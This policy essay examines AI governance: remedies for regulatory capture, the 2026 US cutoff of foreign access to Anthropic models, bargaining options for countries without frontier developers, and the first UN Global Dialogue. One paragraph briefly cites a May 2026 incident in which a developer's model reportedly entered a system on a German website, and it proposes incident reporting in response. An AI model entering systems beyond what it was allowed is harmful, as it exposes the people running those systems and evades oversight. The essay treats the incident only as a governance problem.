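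Frontier developers have backed laws that largely spare start-ups, so the evidence doesn't fit a simple plot to shut them out. The charge of capture is more plausible for particular clauses, such as an early override of state laws or a slowdown that keeps every company in its current rank. Legislators can reject those clauses and keep the testing requirements.

Sacks would rather have courts make companies pay for the harm their products cause than have officials approve models in advance, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability leaves fewer officials for companies to influence, but courts still need experts to explain what a careful developer would have done, and many of those experts work for developers.

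### Keeping the knowledge and limiting the influence

Birhane and colleagues look to tobacco control for remedies. Reformers there want binding rules on officials' contacts with companies and a clear separation between public and private interests. A health ministry needs little contact with cigarette companies because it can count smokers and lung cancer cases without their help. But an AI regulator that stopped talking to developers would lose most of what it knows about unreleased models.

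Publishing a record of meetings would let journalists and rival companies compare what a developer says in private with what it says in public. Wei and colleagues heard from experts that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive behind closed doors. The record would have to include what the company asked for and any documents it handed over, with security details removed, because a list of names and dates would not reveal this difference. But publicity did not correct an imbalance at the European Commission, where 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts also doubted that transparency would be enough.

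Publishing drafts lets outsiders see what has changed while they can still object, as civil-society groups did during the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. This works best when the agency must also explain each major change. Otherwise critics can see that a duty was dropped, but not whether officials dropped it because it was unworkable or because a company disliked it.

Seats for civil society and small firms help because these groups have a reason to contradict the large developers. There is some evidence that civil-society groups also add information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American requests for views on AI policy. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, civil-society groups and government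 bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture an agency by controlling its information.

Tran and colleagues measured the submissions people sent, not what officials did with them. They cite earlier research showing that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and an analysis of 854 federal rules which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Outsiders would probably have more effect if agencies invited them before writing a first draft, when the main choices are still open. Small organisations would also need money to take part, since few can spare an engineer for months of meetings. Officials should ask who funds these organisations, because large companies sometimes recruit small ones to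 speak for them, and some AI safety groups accept free use of the developers' models.

Limits on officials taking jobs in industry reduce the reward they can expect for being helpful to a developer. A complete ban would probably do more harm than good, because testing bodies such as UK AISI recruit from developers and many engineers would refuse a job that kept them from going back. A ban of a year or two on lobbying former colleagues would restrict engineers much less, since most would return to engineering. Rules could also require officials to sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about a former employer. Such rules need enforcing, but Wei and colleagues heard that government ethics offices often don't understand AI companies well enough to recognise a conflict of interest.

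These measures do little about election money. Because American courts protect independent political spending, the main remedy is disclosure, which is also imperfect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which cites Sledge's analysis, the group passed over $30 million through companies that had only recently been set up in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

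Expertise inside government is probably the most useful remedy, because it reduces the risk of capture in several ways. An official who can rerun a company's test doesn't have to accept its figures, and an agency with its own engineers can propose a different test when a developer offers one that is too easy. But government experts can still admire the industry or hope to join it, and in seven of the 2024 interviews experts were concerned about deference to companies' technical or social status. The agency therefore also needs conflict-of-interest rules. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all its assigned work, which is only slightly more than AI super PACs spent on the congressional elections.

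## What dialogue offers countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer in their jurisdiction, so even if they hired excellent engineers, they would have no developer to send them to. A minister in Namibia or Portugal can't inspect, license or stop a training run in Texas. The NYU brief describes a gap between the authority to govern and the capability to build. That gap is widest for these governments because they also lack authority over the companies.

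At *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a United Nations session in Geneva in July 2026, Jaan Tallinn described two decisions that control the rest of the world's access to a new model. The developer decides whether to release it, and the developer's home government decides whether foreigners may use it. A country without a developer has to influence one or both of them. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and was an early investor in Anthropic.

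### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug any infrastructure they control.

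The practical damage was probably smaller than these reactions suggest. Fable had been public for only three days, so few hospitals could have come to depend on it. *Who pulls the plug?* (2026), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. But a hospital could lose access in the same way to a model it has used for years.

Cyber defenders had more to lose, since Mythos could help them find flaws in their software before attackers did. Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the Commerce Department first relaxed the controls, all the trusted partners it allowed to use Mythos 5 were American. For a few days, a German company could not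 use Mythos to check its systems for flaws, even if it ran the same software as an approved American company.

Even Britain, with its large testing team, depends on the American government's consent to test new American models before release. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute before release. It has since dropped the request, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

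Many governments want AI that nobody abroad can switch off. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. Shortly before the shutdown, the European Commission had proposed a package aiming for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services and software, though it had not settled who would pay. Oxford professor Sandra Wachter told Nolan that an all-out race may not be worth the cost if European models are only a few percentage points behind. She would rather see Europe build smaller, more efficient models.

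Wachter's advice makes sense for most public services. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines as a backup, and no foreign official can turn it off. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the hospital might depend on China for updates. The advice works less well for cyber defence, where being six months behind could mean attackers have the better model.

The shutdown also hurt American interests. Dean Ball, who had earlier advised the Trump administration on AI, argues in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the shutdown showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own programme for exporting American AI. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013 when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance, says foreign distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. The EU's highest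 court has since struck down two arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

Other countries have some influence over the American government because it wants them to buy American AI and join Pax Silica, its group for securing chip and mineral supplies. Brookings reports that many of the group's 24 signatories want reassurance that they will keep their access to frontier models. At the G7 summit in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners", according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*. The American government could easily withdraw that privilege, so these countries would do better to ask for a written promise that it will give notice before any cutoff and exempt hospitals and cyber defenders.

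### What a country can bargain with

Most countries' strongest leverage over a developer is access to their market, and Italy used it in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training models on the data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, giving people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

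Italy succeeded because it already had a law, an authority willing to enforce it, and demands that OpenAI could easily meet. The changes did not affect how OpenAI tested its models for dangerous abilities. The EU came closer to influencing that kind of testing when it gained early access to a powerful model through its talks over Mythos, but the American government could revoke that access.

The more a requirement costs a developer, the larger the market must be for the developer to comply rather than leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $30 million a year in each of five countries, and one of them requires a yearly outside test that costs $50 million. The developer would leave that country rather than pay. If all five require the same test, leaving would cost the developer $150 million a year, so it pays for the test. But if each country requires its own $50 million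 test, the developer leaves all five, even though their combined market is the same size.

A bloc therefore needs a shared standard. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed starting with "minimal viable interoperability", which includes shared terminology, according to the United Nations transcript of its statement. If governments defined risks and incidents the same way, a small country could accept a test that a British or Japanese institute had already run. It would not need its own laboratory, and the developer would not have to pay for the test twice.

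The bloc's threat of a ban also has to be believable. A ban would hurt the countries' own hospitals and companies, so developers will take the threat more seriously if those users can switch to another model. The American government could weaken the bloc by offering one member privileged access. In the invented example, any two of the five countries are enough to make the developer pay for the test, so the group could lose three members and still get it.

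Governments can often set conditions on what they buy without passing a new law. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, another session of the Geneva meeting, Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, proposed that no company should win a government AI contract until its system has passed independent evaluations. This condition works best for a large buyer with several suppliers to choose from. A small ministry could at least ask for evidence the developer already has, such as the results of British tests. The developer might agree, because sending a document takes little effort.

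A country's data is valuable to a developer only if the developer can't get it elsewhere. Developers have already collected most of the public internet, but they can't collect court records that exist only on paper, or recordings in a language that few people write. A country could trade such data for better models for local users, though probably not for a say in how a developer tests a frontier model.

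Barbados has used control of its data mainly to protect itself. A representative of Amini, which digitised millions of the government's records, told the same session that the records stay in Barbados, on infrastructure the government controls. Officials can use frontier models without sending their most sensitive data abroad. Amini also has to train local staff to take over the system, usually within two to three years. If a foreign government cut off the frontier model, Barbados would still have its records and the people who run the system.

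Countries with cheap electricity and suitable land can bargain with developers, who urgently need both. Before approving a data centre's power connection, a government could ask the company to reserve computing power for the country's universities or to give notice of large training runs. The government's bargaining position may even improve once the data centre is built, because the company can't move the building. But chips go out of date within a few years, and a company that dislikes the new terms can install the replacements elsewhere.

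Hosting data centres also doesn't guarantee access to the models they run. The June order applied to foreigners wherever they were, so a data centre in Norway would not have kept Fable available to Norwegians. Few countries are in a position to host them anyway. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a count that found more than 150 countries have no major hub for AI computing.

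### The first UN Global Dialogue

Camelli and de Mooij also report that 118 countries belonged to none of the other international initiatives on governing AI. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 to give every member state a place to discuss it. Governments do not negotiate treaties there, and its mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly provided no new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and the staff of existing organisations.

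All 193 member states could take part in the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 163 sent delegations. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser. In *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, Richardson recalls her telling delegates that companies often understand AI development better than governments do, and that governments should treat industry as a full partner.

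Companies contributed speeches, data and requests. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that 27 percent of working-age people in richer countries used AI, compared with 15 percent in poorer ones, and that the gap was growing. He also admitted that governance had not kept pace with AI over the previous year and warned about the use of AI in cyberattacks.

The co-chairs did not ask governments to adopt a binding text. Their summary, as UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it, identifies four points on which views were converging:

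- AI could help development, if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build their own capacity to use it.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills still determines which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

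The second session of the United Nations dialogue on AI governance will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. A panel of 40 independent scientists, which presented its first findings in Geneva, will publish another report before the session. Participants in a Brookings discussion noted that the General Assembly has so far approved only this one further session.

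### Seven requests and no duties

The companies' main written contribution was AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by an alliance of African technology businesses. It asks governments to:

- invest in electricity, networks and data centres
- widen access to data and computing power
- train people
- support local start-ups
- adopt flexible rules that work across borders
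- form partnerships with companies
- write policies on how AI uses data

These requests are reasonable, and many governments at the meeting shared them. In the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). But the statement commits companies only to continuing their existing work, and it gives no amounts or dates. It doesn't mention testing frontier models or reporting incidents.

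Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) criticises the Dialogue for this kind of omission. It was published on the blog of the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups. Aneja and Gupta found that speakers and the scientific panel acknowledged serious harms but seldom made clear which companies or governments were responsible. They also saw no clear path from discussion to action, because the UN can't enforce what participants say. They complain too that AI in warfare was barely discussed, though this is really a criticism of the mandate that governments gave the Dialogue.

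The business statement supports their first criticism, since it gives governments seven tasks and developers none. The fourth point in the co-chairs' summary, that nobody can govern AI alone, has the same weakness. It may well be true, but officials can't tell from it who should do what.

The May 2026 incident on a German website, which Reuters linked to OpenAI, suggests a more useful commitment. A developer could promise to tell a country's authorities within 72 hours of discovering that its model has entered a system there. Governments could check whether the developer had kept this promise each time an incident came to light. They could also put the same requirement in their purchasing contracts. Aneja and Gupta likewise want the Dialogue to give governments practical tools, such as procurement standards and ways to report incidents.

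### A forum for everyone or a deal among a few

Supporters of a universal forum point out that AI's harms cross borders, so a country outside the G7 can still suffer a cyberattack by an American model. Guy Ryder, a UN under-secretary-general, argued in Geneva that only the UN can bring every country together with companies and civil society, which makes its conclusions more legitimate than a smaller group's. If most governments come to expect prompt incident reports, a developer that refuses will find it harder to call the demand unreasonable. A shared forum could also save small countries a lot of work. Namibia's technology minister, Emma Theofelus, wants the next session to offer a flexible template that countries can adapt for their own laws.

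Critics can reply that a few American and Chinese companies and their governments will decide how frontier AI develops. An agreement that 193 countries can all accept is likely to be vague, and ministers may mistake attending talks for having a policy. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. The two countries are building separate groups instead. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization that China had proposed.

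Small meetings don't guarantee results either. Three weeks before Geneva, G7 leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, but The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments. Organising the Dialogue took little away from negotiations with Xi Jinping or Sam Altman, because the diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia who organised it would not otherwise have been part of them.

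The risk of diverted effort is greater for governments that have something to bargain with, such as the EU's members, Britain and Norway. They would gain more from agreeing on a common test or purchasing clause than from two days of speeches. Chatham House suggests using the Dialogue as a foundation for cooperation among regions and middle powers, which would serve these governments better. The five countries in the invented example could agree on their test in a side meeting in New York without waiting for the other 188.
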